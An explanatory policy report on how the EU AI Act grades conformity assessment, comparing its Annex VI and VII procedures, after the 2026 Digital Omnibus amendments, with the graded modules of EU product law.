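# Grading EU AI Act conformity assessment by AI capability, and the independent testing of highly capable systems

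## How EU product law grades its checks before sale

Conformity assessment is the process of showing that a product or system meets the legal requirements that apply to it. In the European Union it takes place before sale, through standard procedures called modules, which range from a manufacturer's check of its own work to close examination by an outside body. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, uses this method but has no modules graded by capability. A system's procedure depends on its use, regardless of what else it can do, and the most capable models fall under separate duties that don't include conformity assessment. Two open questions are what modules graded by capability would consist of and who could carry out the strictest ones. Answering them requires knowing how the existing modules work and why legislators choose one over another.

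This report uses three terms from the AI Act. A provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark. Most other product laws call this the manufacturer. A high-risk AI system is one that must undergo conformity assessment because of its use, either as a safety-relevant part of a regulated product, such as a machine, or for a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes education, employment and law enforcement. A general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into many systems.

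### From essential requirement to market surveillance

The common template for EU product laws is the New Legislative Framework. It dates from 2008, when the legislators adopted two acts on the same day (European Parliamentary Research Service [EPRS], 2026). Regulation (EC) No 765/2008 covers accreditation, the official attestation that a testing or certification body is competent. The European Parliament and Council's *Decision No 768/2008/EC on a common framework for the marketing of products* (2008) contains the model provisions for product laws, including the modules. The Product Compliance Institute (2025) counts 30 EU legal acts aligned with the framework.

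The Decision is reference text that places duties on manufacturers only when another law, such as one on toys, lifts or radio equipment, copies it in. Parliament and Council could not legally oblige later legislators to use the text, so they recorded a "clear political commitment" to it and allowed departures, with reasons, where a sector needs them. Medical devices are one such departure. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) notes that the two medical device regulations use their own procedures instead of the modules. Legislators would therefore be free to write special modules for AI.

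A law built on the template starts from essential requirements, which set the results a product must achieve and leave the engineering to the manufacturer. A helmet law, for example, would require protection against a blow without specifying the foam. Parliament and Council require the wording to be precise enough to create binding obligations and to let an assessor judge a product against it even where no technical standard exists.

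Harmonised standards supply the engineering detail. A European standardisation body adopts such a standard at the Commission's request. Once the Official Journal publishes its reference, a product that follows the standard benefits from a "presumption of conformity", which means the law presumes that it meets the requirements the standard covers. Manufacturers may use their own solution instead, but must then describe in their technical documentation how it meets the requirements. Orgalim's *Position paper on revision of the NLF*, which gives the view of Europe's technology industries, stresses that even manufacturers who follow a standard remain fully responsible for assessing all the risks of the product, because only that assessment shows which requirements and standards are relevant.

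Standards take six years on average to write. In October 2026 the Commission proposed rules meant to cut this to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*. The proposal would also let firms use interim outputs to support conformity, and would clarify when the Commission may fall back on "common specifications", a substitute for standards that are not ready. Parliament and Council must agree before it takes effect. Even four years is long for a fast-moving technology, and without a standard firms cannot rely on the presumption of conformity.

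To have a product assessed, the manufacturer first compiles technical documentation and then follows the module that the sectoral law prescribes. The documentation includes a description of the product, design drawings, the standards applied, calculations, test reports and a risk analysis. Some modules involve a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to carry out third-party assessment under that law. The manufacturer is still obliged to have the product assessed, because Parliament and Council reasoned that nobody knows the design and production process better. Their Decision also permits a law to give the assessment to public authorities, provided that any technical bodies those authorities rely on meet the same criteria as notified bodies, but none of the modules A to H uses that option.

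If the product passes, the manufacturer signs a declaration of conformity and assumes responsibility for the product's compliance. One declaration covers all the EU laws that apply, and the manufacturer normally keeps it for ten years. A 2026 text from the Council of the EU would require manufacturers to draw it up only in electronic form under several product regulations, including the one on protective equipment. The manufacturer also affixes the CE marking to indicate that the product meets all the requirements that apply. A notified body's number follows the marking only if the body took part in controlling production. A CE marking without a number can therefore appear both on products whose design a notified body examined closely and on products that no outside body checked.

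Once a product is on sale, national market surveillance authorities can evaluate it if they suspect it presents a risk, order its maker to correct it, and have it withdrawn from the supply chain or recalled from users. If another member state or the Commission objects to a national measure, the Commission decides whether the measure was justified. An authority may act even against a product that has passed its assessment and complies with every requirement, if the product endangers health, safety or another protected public interest.

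The European Commission (2026) is revising the framework. It consulted the public from November 2025 to February 2026, partly on how to adapt the modules to digital product information and updated assessment processes, and expected to adopt a proposal in the third quarter of 2026. On 10 September, Euronews' *EU Commission eyes import overhaul to crack down on illegal products* (2026) described a draft law with centralised enforcement, liability for online marketplaces and a market surveillance fee. New modules would take time to reach any product because, as Jacobs and colleagues point out, legislators would first have to write them into each sectoral law and could alter them again at that stage.

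### What each module does

The modules go back to a 1993 Council decision, which the 2008 Decision replaced. Each covers a product's design, its production, or both, and sets how much an outsider is involved. In the table, "in-house body" means an accredited testing unit within the manufacturer's company. The unit must be separate from design, production and sales.

| Module | Who examines the design | Who checks production | What a third party does |
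|---|---|---|---|
| A: internal production control | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | Nothing |
| A1: A plus supervised product testing | Manufacturer | Manufacturer, with tests on every unit | An in-house body or notified body tests specific aspects of each unit, or oversees the tests |
| A2: A plus random product checks | Manufacturer | Manufacturer, with outside sampling | An in-house body or notified body samples and tests finished products at intervals it sets |
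| B: type examination | Notified body | Nobody; another module must follow | Examines the documentation, a specimen or both, and issues a certificate for the type |
| C: conformity to type | Already done under B | Manufacturer | Nothing beyond B |
| C1: C plus supervised product testing | Already done under B | Manufacturer, with tests on every unit | As in A1 |
| C2: C plus random product checks | Already done under B | Manufacturer, with outside sampling | As in A2 |
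| D: production quality assurance | Already done under B | Manufacturer, under an approved quality system for production and final testing | A notified body approves and audits the quality system |
| E: product quality assurance | Already done under B | Manufacturer, under an approved quality system for final inspection and testing only | A notified body approves and audits the quality system |
| F: product verification | Already done under B | Notified body | Tests every product, or a random sample from each lot, and issues certificates |
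| G: unit verification | Notified body | Notified body | Examines and tests the individual product and certifies it |
| H: full quality assurance | Manufacturer, under an approved quality system | Manufacturer, under the same system | A notified body approves and audits the system for design, production and testing |
| H1: H plus design examination | Notified body, as well as the manufacturer's own controls | Manufacturer, under the same system | As in H, and examines the design and issues a certificate for it |

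Under Module A, no outside body takes part, but the manufacturer must document the design, analyse the risks, control production and declare conformity on its sole responsibility. A surveillance authority can later ask for the documentation. Modules A1 and A2 add tests of finished products by an outside or in-house body, but still leave the design to the manufacturer.

Under Module B, a notified body examines the product's design. Depending on the sectoral law, it may examine a complete specimen, the documentation together with specimens of critical parts, or the documentation alone. If the manufacturer has followed harmonised standards, the body checks that they were applied correctly. Otherwise, it must judge directly whether the manufacturer's alternative satisfies the essential requirements, which is harder. If the body refuses a certificate, it must give detailed reasons. After certification,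 the manufacturer must report any modification that may affect conformity and obtain additional approval for it, and the notified body must follow changes in the state of the art that may mean the approved type no longer complies. The body's evaluation report generally stays confidential unless the manufacturer agrees to release it.

A type certificate covers the design but not whether the factory reproduces it faithfully, so module B is always combined with a module for production. Module C leaves production to the manufacturer. Under D, the notified body audits the whole production process, and under E it audits only the final inspection and testing. Under F, it tests the products themselves, either all of them or a random sample from lots that the manufacturer has kept homogeneous. Modules D1, E1 and F1 keep the production checks of D, E and F but drop the type examination and rely on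 the manufacturer to document the design.

Under Module G, a notified body examines and tests a single product, so the module suits one-off goods. If no standard prescribes the tests, the body decides which are appropriate, as it does under Module F.

Under H, by contrast, the notified body approves an organisation. It visits the premises, assesses how the manufacturer designs, builds and tests its products, and reviews the documentation for one model in each product category. Afterwards it audits the manufacturer periodically and may visit unannounced to run product tests. It does not certify each design, but H1 adds a separate design examination, after which the manufacturer must report relevant design changes and get them approved. The AI Act's third-party procedure, in Annex VII, largely mirrors H1, according to Jacobs and colleagues. Like Module A, the self-assessment in Annex VI involves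 no notified body.

The modules differ in the kind of evidence they provide as well as in strictness, so their letters do not form a single scale. Parliament and Council described a menu running from the least to the most stringent procedure, and A is clearly the lightest. But G relies on testing the product, which shows how that product behaved under the test, while H relies on an audit, which shows that the company has sound habits, from which one infers that its products are probably sound too. Jacobs and colleagues observe that modules B, C, F and G include no mandatory audit of the quality system. A third party can therefore examine a product thoroughly and learn little about how its maker will handle the next version. H has the opposite weakness, since a well-run company can still produce a bad design.

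The production checks in modules D, E and F look for variation between units, so they reveal little about software, whose copies are identical. Most software faults arise in design or in a later update.

### How legislators choose

Each sectoral law lists the modules allowed for each class of product, and the manufacturer chooses where the law lists more than one. Article 4 of the Decision sets four criteria for legislators deciding which modules to list. The module must suit the type of product, and the assessment must match the type and degree of risk. Where third-party involvement is mandatory, legislators must consider the manufacturer's need for a choice between quality assurance and product certification. They must also avoid modules that would be too burdensome for the risks the law covers. For custom-made products and small series, the law must ease the technical and administrative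 conditions.

*The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022), the European Commission's handbook on product law, turns these criteria into a rule that the legislator should select the least onerous module that suits the product and its hazards. The Guide is not legally binding, though *Updates to EU Blue Guide* (2022), a notice from ICAEW, the British chartered accountants' institute, calls it key to interpreting the rules. Under the Guide's rule, whoever wants more checking has to justify it. For example, a legislator who proposes Module H1 for a class of product should be able to explain why Module A, or Module B with C, would leave a hazard uncovered.

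The European Commission's *Differences between conformity assessment modules* (2008) states that the aim is to have as few procedures as possible while offering enough variety to fit the widest range of products. A manufacturer that encounters Module B in one law should find much the same procedure in the next. Creating new modules for AI would reduce that consistency more than assigning existing modules to new classes would, so it would need to be justified.

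### Protective equipment

Regulation (EU) 2016/425 on personal protective equipment has one of the clearest grading systems in EU product law. It sorts helmets, gloves, masks and harnesses into three categories by the risks they protect the wearer against.

Category I is a closed list of minimal risks, including superficial mechanical injury, contact with surfaces no hotter than 50 °C, and ordinary sunlight. Gardening gloves fall into this category, and their manufacturer uses Module A. Category III is a closed list of risks that may cause death or irreversible damage to health. These include oxygen-deficient atmospheres, harmful biological agents, falls from a height, drowning, electric shock, and heat comparable to air at 100 °C or more. Category II covers all other risks, such as those that bicycle helmets protect against.

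For category II the law requires B with C. A notified body examines the design of the helmet and certifies the type, after which the manufacturer looks after production alone. For category III, B stays in place and the manufacturer chooses between C2 and D for production. Take a respirator that protects against harmful dust. Under C2 a notified body tests samples of the finished masks at least once a year, and under D it audits the quality system of the factory. (A category III item made as a single unit to fit an individual user may follow the category II route.)

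Each step up in category adds a different outside check. Category II adds an outside examination of the design. Category III keeps that examination formally the same and adds outside monitoring of production, because one badly made respirator in a good batch can kill the person wearing it.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The graded checks in the Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, are more directly relevant to AI because much of what the Act covers is software. It sets cybersecurity requirements for "products with digital elements", broadly hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. Under the text adopted in 2024, its main duties apply from 11 December 2027.

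| Class | Examples | Procedures open to the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Photo editors, most games | A, or a stricter procedure by choice |
| Important, class I | Password managers, browsers, operating systems | A if the manufacturer fully applies the relevant standards, common specifications or certification scheme; otherwise B with C, or H |
| Important, class II | Firewalls, hypervisors | B with C, H, or a European cybersecurity certificate where a suitable scheme exists |
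| Critical | Smartcards, smart meter gateways | A European cybersecurity certificate if the Commission has made one mandatory; otherwise the class II procedures |

The production modules D, E and F are missing, which fits the nature of software. A manufacturer that needs a third party chooses whether a notified body examines its design (module B) or audits its development organisation (module H).

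In class I, the procedure depends only partly on hazard. If two companies sell equally dangerous password managers, the one that follows a harmonised standard in full can assess itself, while the one that follows half of it needs a notified body. The legislators treated an agreed technical solution as a partial substitute for outside scrutiny because they thought it left less to judge. Where no such solution exists, every class I manufacturer has to go to a notified body. The Act makes an exception for free and open-source software in the important classes, whose manufacturers may use Module A if they publish the technical documentation.

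A product's class depends on its core functionality. Including an important component does not by itself move the whole product into a higher class, so a phone with a built-in browser is not classed as a browser. This keeps the number of products in the highest classes small, but it leaves some of what a product can do out of the classification.

### What the ladders measure

Protective equipment faces stricter checks the more severe the injury it is meant to prevent. The 50 °C and 100 °C thresholds describe the wearer's surroundings, where the danger lies, so the category reflects what happens to a person if the equipment fails. The Cyber Resilience Act grades products by how much else depends on them. A product counts as important if it performs a function critical to the security of other products or networks, or if someone who subverted it could disrupt or damage many other products or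 harm its users. A password manager can qualify without being able to injure anyone, because a great deal else relies on it. For the critical class, the legislators considered whether essential services depend on the product and whether an incident could disrupt critical supply chains.

Neither law grades a product by how well it performs. A respirator that filters twice as well stays in category III, and a faster firewall stays in class II. The Machinery Regulation comes somewhat closer to grading by a technical property. Jacobs and colleagues note that it requires third-party involvement for machinery whose safety functions rely on self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning. That requirement still depends on the use of a technique in a safety role, not on how capable the system is.

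A glove maker or a firewall vendor can find the right class for a product by comparing its description with an annex, before any testing. An AI system's capability is harder to judge from a description. If capability set the class, someone would have to measure it first, and the result would determine how strict the later assessment had to be. Providers would then have an interest in a low result.

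The grading schemes also differ in how they treat products that aren't on any list. Unlisted protective equipment falls into category II and must be assessed by a notified body, while unlisted software falls into the default class and its maker assesses it alone. If AI systems were graded by capability, the choice of default tier would likewise determine how every system whose abilities had not yet been measured is treated.

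## The AI Act's two assessment procedures and which systems get them

The AI Act contains two conformity assessment procedures of its own. Under Annex VI, which the Act calls internal control, the provider carries out the whole assessment. Under Annex VII, a notified body examines the individual system's technical documentation and the provider's quality management system, meaning its documented arrangements for designing, testing, changing and monitoring AI systems. AI systems inside regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices, mostly follow the procedure in the relevant product law, with parts of Annex VII added.

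All of these routes check compliance with the same essential requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act. The requirements cover risk management, data quality, documentation, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

### Annex VI: the provider checks itself

Internal control takes up less than a page of law. In artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI*, an online copy of the text, point 1 only names the procedure, and the remaining three points tell the provider what to do:

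1. Verify that its quality management system complies with Article 17.
2. Examine the technical documentation to assess whether the system meets the essential requirements.
3. Verify that the design and development process, and the arrangements for monitoring the system after sale, are consistent with that documentation.

Under Annex VI, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants would assess the software itself, and no outsider would review its technical documentation before sale. The company would confirm that it has written procedures for testing and changing the software, that the evidence in the documentation supports claims such as the stated accuracy, and that its engineers built the product the documentation describes. Annex VI prescribes no test, so the assessment's only evidence of how the software behaves is what the documentation contains.

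Annex VI requires slightly more than Module A, which includes no quality system, but the check happens only once. Jacobs and colleagues, who work at the German Accreditation Body but write in their own name, point out that Annex VI has no equivalent of the continuing surveillance in Annex VII. The provider must still monitor its system after sale, but no notified body audits whether it does.

How much paperwork a provider must produce depends partly on its size. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It lets small and medium-sized companies, and the next size up ("small mid-caps"), supply their technical documentation on a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept. The quality management system must also be proportionate to the organisation's size, while remaining rigorous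 enough for compliance. A ten-person company can use the simplified form however capable its system is.

### Annex VII: a notified body checks the provider and the system

The provider makes two applications under Annex VII, according to the European Commission's online edition of the Act. In the one that concerns the organisation, the provider submits the documentation of its quality management system, a list of all the AI systems it covers, the technical documentation for each of them, and a description of how it keeps the quality system effective. It also declares that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body, which prevents it from applying to several and keeping the most favourable answer. The notified body decides whether the quality system satisfies Article 17 and gives its reasons. If the provider later wants to change the quality system or add an AI system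 to the list, it must inform the body, which decides whether a reassessment is necessary.

The other application concerns the particular AI system that the provider wants to sell. The notified body first examines the technical documentation and can then investigate further in stages.

Point 4.3 gives the notified body full access to the training, validation and testing data sets, where relevant and only as far as its task requires. Access can be remote, for example through a programming interface. Under point 4.4, the body may require the provider to supply more evidence or run more tests. If the body is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it "shall itself directly carry out adequate tests, as appropriate". The body therefore has a duty to test only when it is dissatisfied, and it judges what counts as adequate.

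Point 4.5 covers access to the model itself, including its parameters, the numerical values set by training. The body must make a reasoned request, need the access to assess conformity, and have already exhausted all other reasonable means and found them insufficient. EU law on intellectual property and trade secrets still applies. A body can test a system's answers under point 4.4 without seeing the parameters, so the restriction mainly affects methods that involve examining the inside of the model or modifying it. The order of the stages suits a system whose faults show up in its documents and data, but an assessor who suspected that ordinary testing was missing something would first have to show that it had failed.

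If the system conforms, the notified body issues a "Union technical documentation assessment certificate", which records the body's conclusions and any conditions for the certificate's validity. If not, the body refuses the certificate and gives detailed reasons. If the problem is the training data, the body must explain what was wrong with the data, and the provider must retrain the system before applying again. After certification, the provider must report any planned change that could affect the system's compliance or intended purpose. The body then decides whether the change requires a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate.

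Surveillance under point 5 concerns the quality management system. The provider must let the notified body into the premises where it designs, develops and tests its systems, and the notified body carries out periodic audits. During the audits, the notified body may run additional tests on the systems it has certified, but it doesn't have to.

### How Annex VII differs from Module H1

Annex VII and Module H1 both require an approved quality system, a separate certificate for the individual product and later audits. But H1, as worded in the EU's 2008 Decision, differs from Annex VII in ways that matter for software whose behaviour is hard to predict.

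Annex VII gives the notified body more ways to examine the product than H1 does. In an H1 design examination, the body examines the documentation and supporting evidence that the manufacturer submits, including, where necessary, results from the manufacturer's own laboratory or one it has hired. H1 does not mention data sets or any equivalent of a trained model, and its design examination does not require the body to run tests when the manufacturer's are unconvincing.

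H1's oversight of the company is stricter in several respects. It requires a visit to the premises before approval and at least one auditor with experience of the product technology, whereas Annex VII requires neither for the initial audit. Under H1, both applications go to the same notified body. Under Annex VII, the provider applies for the documentation review to "a notified body of their choice", which seems to allow a different one. H1 also lets the body make unannounced visits and test products during them, while Annex VII mentions only periodic audits.

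Annex VII's most consequential omission is a duty to respond to new knowledge. Under H1, the notified body must follow changes in the generally acknowledged state of the art and determine whether they call an approved design into question. If researchers published a new way around a certified AI system's safeguards, H1's wording would oblige the body to consider whether the design still complied. Annex VII obliges it to reassess the system when the provider changes something, which hasn't happened in this case. The provider's own monitoring or the next audit might find the problem.

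### Which systems follow which procedure

The European Commission's *Article 43* assigns the assessment procedures. The 2026 omnibus amendment left its rules for systems listed in Annex III unchanged but set new rules for products.

| AI system | Procedure | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems (Annex III, point 1), with harmonised standards or common specifications fully applied | Annex VI or Annex VII, at the provider's choice | Use, and reliance on standards |
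| Biometric systems in all other cases | Annex VII | Use, and reliance on standards |
| Other uses in Annex III (points 2 to 8) | Annex VI | Use |
| High-risk AI in products under Annex I, Section A, such as toys, lifts and medical devices | The procedure in the product law, plus parts of Annex VII | The class of product and, under some laws, reliance on standards |
| High-risk AI in products under Annex I, Section B, such as cars, aircraft and machinery | The product law | The type of product |
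| All other AI systems | None | They are not high-risk |

Biometric systems include those that identify people at a distance, sort them into categories by their physical features or infer their emotions. Their providers must use a notified body if neither harmonised standards nor common specifications are available, if they have applied a harmonised standard only in part or not at all, or if they have not applied available common specifications. If the Official Journal has published a standard with a restriction, they need a notified body for the restricted part. The Cyber Resilience Act has a similar rule for password managers. Because the AI Act's standards are late, the self-assessment option has little practical value until those standards or common specifications are available.

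If the customer is a law enforcement, immigration or asylum authority, or an EU institution, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body, so the provider cannot choose one. In these cases the AI Act takes up the general framework's unused option of assessment by a public authority.

Points 2 to 8 of Annex III cover critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Under the Act, providers of these systems "shall follow" internal control, the procedure in Annex VI. The provider of an exam-marking system, for example, cannot opt for a stricter procedure, as a maker of ordinary software can under the Cyber Resilience Act. It can hire an outside auditor, but the audit would not replace the Annex VI procedure. The Commission can extend Annex VII to these uses by delegated act (Article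 43(6)).

For products, the route depends on how the product law classifies the whole product. An AI safety component, or an AI system that is itself a regulated product, counts as high-risk only if the product law requires a third-party assessment. The provider then follows the product law's procedure, even if the system also has a use listed in Annex III. For example, a medical device that infers a patient's emotions would follow the medical device procedure instead of the route for biometrics. Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, confirms in its statement on the omnibus agreement that its members will continue to assess a device and its AI component in one integrated procedure.

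The omnibus moved machinery to Section B of Annex I, whose products are almost entirely outside the AI Act's rules. The Commission must now add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. EU legislators told the Commission to ensure a level of protection consistent with the AI Act.

The AI Office is responsible for the third-party assessment of some systems built on a general-purpose model that the system's provider, or a company in the same group, developed. It entrusts the assessment to a notified body (Article 75(1e)).

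None of these branches depends on how capable the system is. Two companies that sell hiring software would both follow Annex VI and assess themselves, even if one used a small statistical model that can only score CVs and the other used a leading language model that can also write software and search computer networks for weaknesses. Yet a basic program that guesses a customer's mood from a photograph needs a notified body unless its provider has fully applied the relevant standards. Jacobs and colleagues similarly conclude that the properties of an AI system in a product do not decide which procedure it gets.

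Two additions from July 2026 do refer to technical characteristics. A new Annex XIV lists codes for types of technology, including one for generative AI and another that covers agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The codes define which systems a notified body may assess, but do not affect which assessment procedure applies. The second addition bans AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban can apply to a system never intended for that purpose if its "design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functionalities" make such images a foreseeable and reproducible result and the safeguards are inadequate. The legislators therefore made a prohibition depend partly on what a system can do, but did not do the same for the choice of assessment procedure in Article 43.

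### Gaps in the product route

Jacobs and colleagues mapped the product route to test how well it works. Their table sets 31 procedures from the AI Act, the product laws in Section A and the 2008 Decision against the product categories in each law. A cross means that a manufacturer may use a procedure for a category, and numbers beside the crosses show which procedures it must combine and which are alternatives. They finished before the omnibus became law, so their entries for machinery are out of date, but the method still shows what the AI Act takes from other laws.

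As a result, the available modules vary by product. Every module in the 2008 Decision is available for at least some products, but H1, the module most similar to Annex VII, appears only in the laws on lifts and cableways. Many product categories allow combinations of modules that do not require an audit of the quality system, such as type examination (B) followed by the manufacturer's own control of production (C).

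One example is a cycling helmet with an AI-triggered airbag. If the law on protective equipment places it in category II, the manufacturer uses module B with module C. Under the original AI Act, a notified body would have examined the helmet's design and the AI system's documentation, with access to data and further tests if needed. No one outside the company would have audited how it handles updates or unexpected failures.

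Jacobs and colleagues consider such an assessment inconclusive for many AI systems. Some systems continue to learn and may get worse, for instance when their outputs influence the data they learn from and amplify a bias. Others work in ways that an examiner cannot fully trace, so a single inspection may miss important behaviour. The assessment must then also consider how the provider responds to surprises, and only repeated audits can show whether it follows its own procedures. The same applies to systems that don't learn after sale, since a provider may replace the underlying model several times during a product's life.

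The classification rule creates a different gap. AI in a product is high-risk only if the product law requires a third-party assessment, and that law may waive it for reasons unrelated to AI. The Medical Devices Regulation waives it for custom-made devices other than implants in class III, the highest risk class. Jacobs and colleagues give the example of custom-made software that informs diagnosis or treatment, where a wrong decision could kill the patient. The software belongs to class III but is not an implant, so no notified body has to assess it. It therefore isn't high-risk under the AI Act and doesn't have to meet the Act's essential requirements. They think the legislators probably overlooked this and call for an urgent correction. The omnibus clarified what counts as a safety component but kept the third-party assessment condition.

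### How the 2026 amendment changed the product route

In its 2025 omnibus proposal, the Commission addressed the missing audits by adding a quality management system assessment to every product procedure. It also deleted the sentence that applied points 4.3 to 4.5 of Annex VII and the rule on retraining. Jacobs and colleagues objected that this would create the opposite weakness. A manufacturer using Module H, which relies on quality assurance alone, could have obtained approval for its organisation without a mandatory assessment of the AI system itself.

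BSI, a certification company that acts as a notified body under other EU laws, made the same objection in a position paper (BSI, 2026). It warned that bias or gaps in the data could go undetected and asked the legislators to restore the deleted references. BSI earns money from such assessments, but the accreditation experts had reached the same view by comparing the procedures. Parliament and the Council restored the references.

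| Added to the product law's own procedure | Original Act (2024) | Commission proposal (2025) | Adopted text (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment of the quality management system | No | Yes | Yes, with later surveillance |
| Access to data sets, further tests and, as a last resort, access to the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Retraining if the training data fail the requirements | Yes | No | Yes |

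In the helmet example, the notified body would now examine the AI system's documentation, could investigate further, and would also audit the manufacturer. To limit duplication, the manufacturer may build the AI Act's quality requirements into the quality system it already runs under the product law. The adopted text therefore meets the central objection, at least where a notified body takes part.

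Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has applied harmonised standards in full. The amended Article 43(3) keeps this option for products with high-risk AI, provided that the manufacturer has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the essential requirements of the AI Act. Under the same paragraph, a high-risk AI component does not by itself require a third-party procedure. The paragraph also applies the Annex VII points on audits, data and tests to all high-risk AI in Section A products. Those points assign tasks to a notified body, but the paragraph doesn't specify who performs them when the manufacturer lawfully works without one.

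The new wording helps settle an earlier dispute over classification. Read literally, the Act could mean that a product with a self-assessment option does not "require" third-party assessment, so that its AI component isn't high-risk. Jacobs and colleagues rejected that reading because it would make the rule on standards in Article 43(3) pointless. The amended paragraph supports them because it refers to manufacturers who have the self-assessment option and whose products still contain high-risk AI.

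The Commission may still narrow the product route. By 2 August 2027 it must specify where a product law already protects people at least as well as a particular AI Act requirement, so that the product law can apply instead. The EU's amendment allows this for most of the essential requirements and the duty to have a quality management system, provided that the overall level of protection does not fall.

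### When the rules start, and which systems stay outside them

The essential requirements apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III (originally 2 August 2026) and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products (originally 2 August 2027). The legislators said they delayed these dates because standards, guidance and national authorities were late. They did not postpone Article 43, which has formally applied since August 2026, but there are no systems to assign to a procedure until the rules on classification and the essential requirements take effect.

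Notified bodies also need the time. Those already working under a Section A product law may assess high-risk AI under their existing status if an authority has checked their independence and competence. They must still apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Team-NB doubts its sector will be ready. It expects designation to begin only after further implementing acts, perhaps in early 2027, which would leave less than two years to designate the bodies and then assess the devices.

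Many systems will never go through either procedure, because Article 111(2) exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the rules start to apply. They come under the Act only if their design changes significantly after that date. The exemption covers a whole "type and model", so a provider that has lawfully sold a single unit before that date may keep selling the same model without certification for as long as the design stays the same. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

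The exemption drew criticism while legislators were still negotiating. In *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, Soares (2026) reports an example from Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, of a hiring system that could stay outside the rules indefinitely if it reaches the market before 2 December 2027. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, saw an incentive to launch systems early, especially the riskiest ones, because they face the most obligations. These are predictions, and Soares gives no figures on how many providers are launching early for this reason. The final text does not remove the incentive for systems supplied to private customers.

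How long a system keeps its exemption depends on what counts as a significant change. Recital 177 of the original Act equates the term in substance with "substantial modification". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, defines that as a change that the provider did not plan for in the initial assessment and that either affects compliance with the essential requirements or alters the intended purpose. This test is harder to apply to an exempt system because there is no initial assessment to compare with. A provider that replaced the model inside an old hiring tool with a much more capable one would have to consider whether the new model affected, for example, accuracy or human oversight. The increase in capability alone would not end the exemption.

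## Capability level, intended purpose and risk class

The AI Act classifies AI systems by use but treats models differently. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that Parliament's research service last updated in October 2026, the Act regulates AI systems based on the risks they pose and general-purpose models based on their capabilities. Grading modules by capability would extend the approach used for models to systems.

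Capability level means the most a user can get a system to do with prompts, tools and computing power. The Act sets no such levels for AI systems, and the test results that might establish them are open to doubt.

Article 3(12) defines intended purpose, and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains the definition. Intended purpose is the use for which the provider intends the system, including the specific context and conditions, as the provider describes them in its instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documentation. An official can therefore establish it by reading these materials. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is by definition outside the intended purpose.

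Risk class is the resulting legal category. An AI system may be prohibited, high-risk or neither, and a general-purpose model may or may not count as having systemic risk. Legislators judged the risk of a whole group of uses in advance, and nobody repeats that assessment for each system in the group. The class therefore doesn't measure a system's risk, which the Act defines as the probability of harm combined with its severity.

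Four cases show how far these notions can come apart. The entry for the assistant follows the Commission's draft, which is not binding.

| Case | Capability | Intended purpose | Risk class |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small machine-learning program that ranks CVs | Low | Selecting job applicants | High-risk |
| A leading AI assistant with no declared high-risk use | Very high | General | High-risk, unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses |
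| One model in both a recruitment tool and a recipe app | The same model in both | Different | The recruitment tool is high-risk, the recipe app is not |
| A coding assistant that gains access to a company's servers | Rises with the tools | Writing and maintaining software | Not high-risk, unless the software work itself falls under a listed use |

### A simple program in a high-risk use

In an example from the Commission's draft that is close to the CV ranker, a tool compares CVs with a job description and gives recruiters scores or a list of the top five candidates. The recruiters may overrule it, but the Commission still considers the tool high-risk because its scores are a primary input to the decision. For uses listed in Annex III, the draft calls the intended purpose "the only relevant determinant" of the class. Requiring a person to approve each result doesn't change the class.

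Providers have a financial reason to look for such ways out. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, cite estimates that compliance can cost up to €400,000 for some systems and models. They predict that firms will comply with the letter of the Act while steering their products into less regulated categories, for instance by adding nominal human involvement so that a product arguably no longer meets the definition of an AI system. Because the Act was new, they had little direct evidence and relied mostly on precedents from other fields.

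Article 6(3) exempts systems in Annex III that pose no significant risk of harm. The provider must show that its system meets one of four conditions, such as performing only a narrow procedural task or a preparatory one. A system that profiles people cannot qualify. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the exemption could be narrower than many providers expect.

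The draft illustrates the exemption with software that writes job descriptions. If a recruiter has already listed the tasks and qualifications, the software performs a narrow procedural task and is exempt. If the software works out the qualifications itself, it is high-risk, because those qualifications affect who gets the job. Both programs could run on the same language model, but the provider has handed more of the decision to the second.

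### When a general-purpose system becomes high-risk

A general-purpose AI system, such as a chatbot built on a large language model, has no single purpose to compare with Annex III, and Article 6 contains no separate test for it. The European Commission proposes to look at everything the provider has published or agreed with customers, including its terms of service and usage policy. If these materials present the system as broadly applicable and do not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, which would make the system high-risk.

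A sentence in the terms of service would not prevent this if the provider's examples or advertising promoted the excluded use. The limits must be clear, concrete and consistent across all materials. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, thinks this standard may be hard to meet, since many providers advertise their general-purpose products for recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions.

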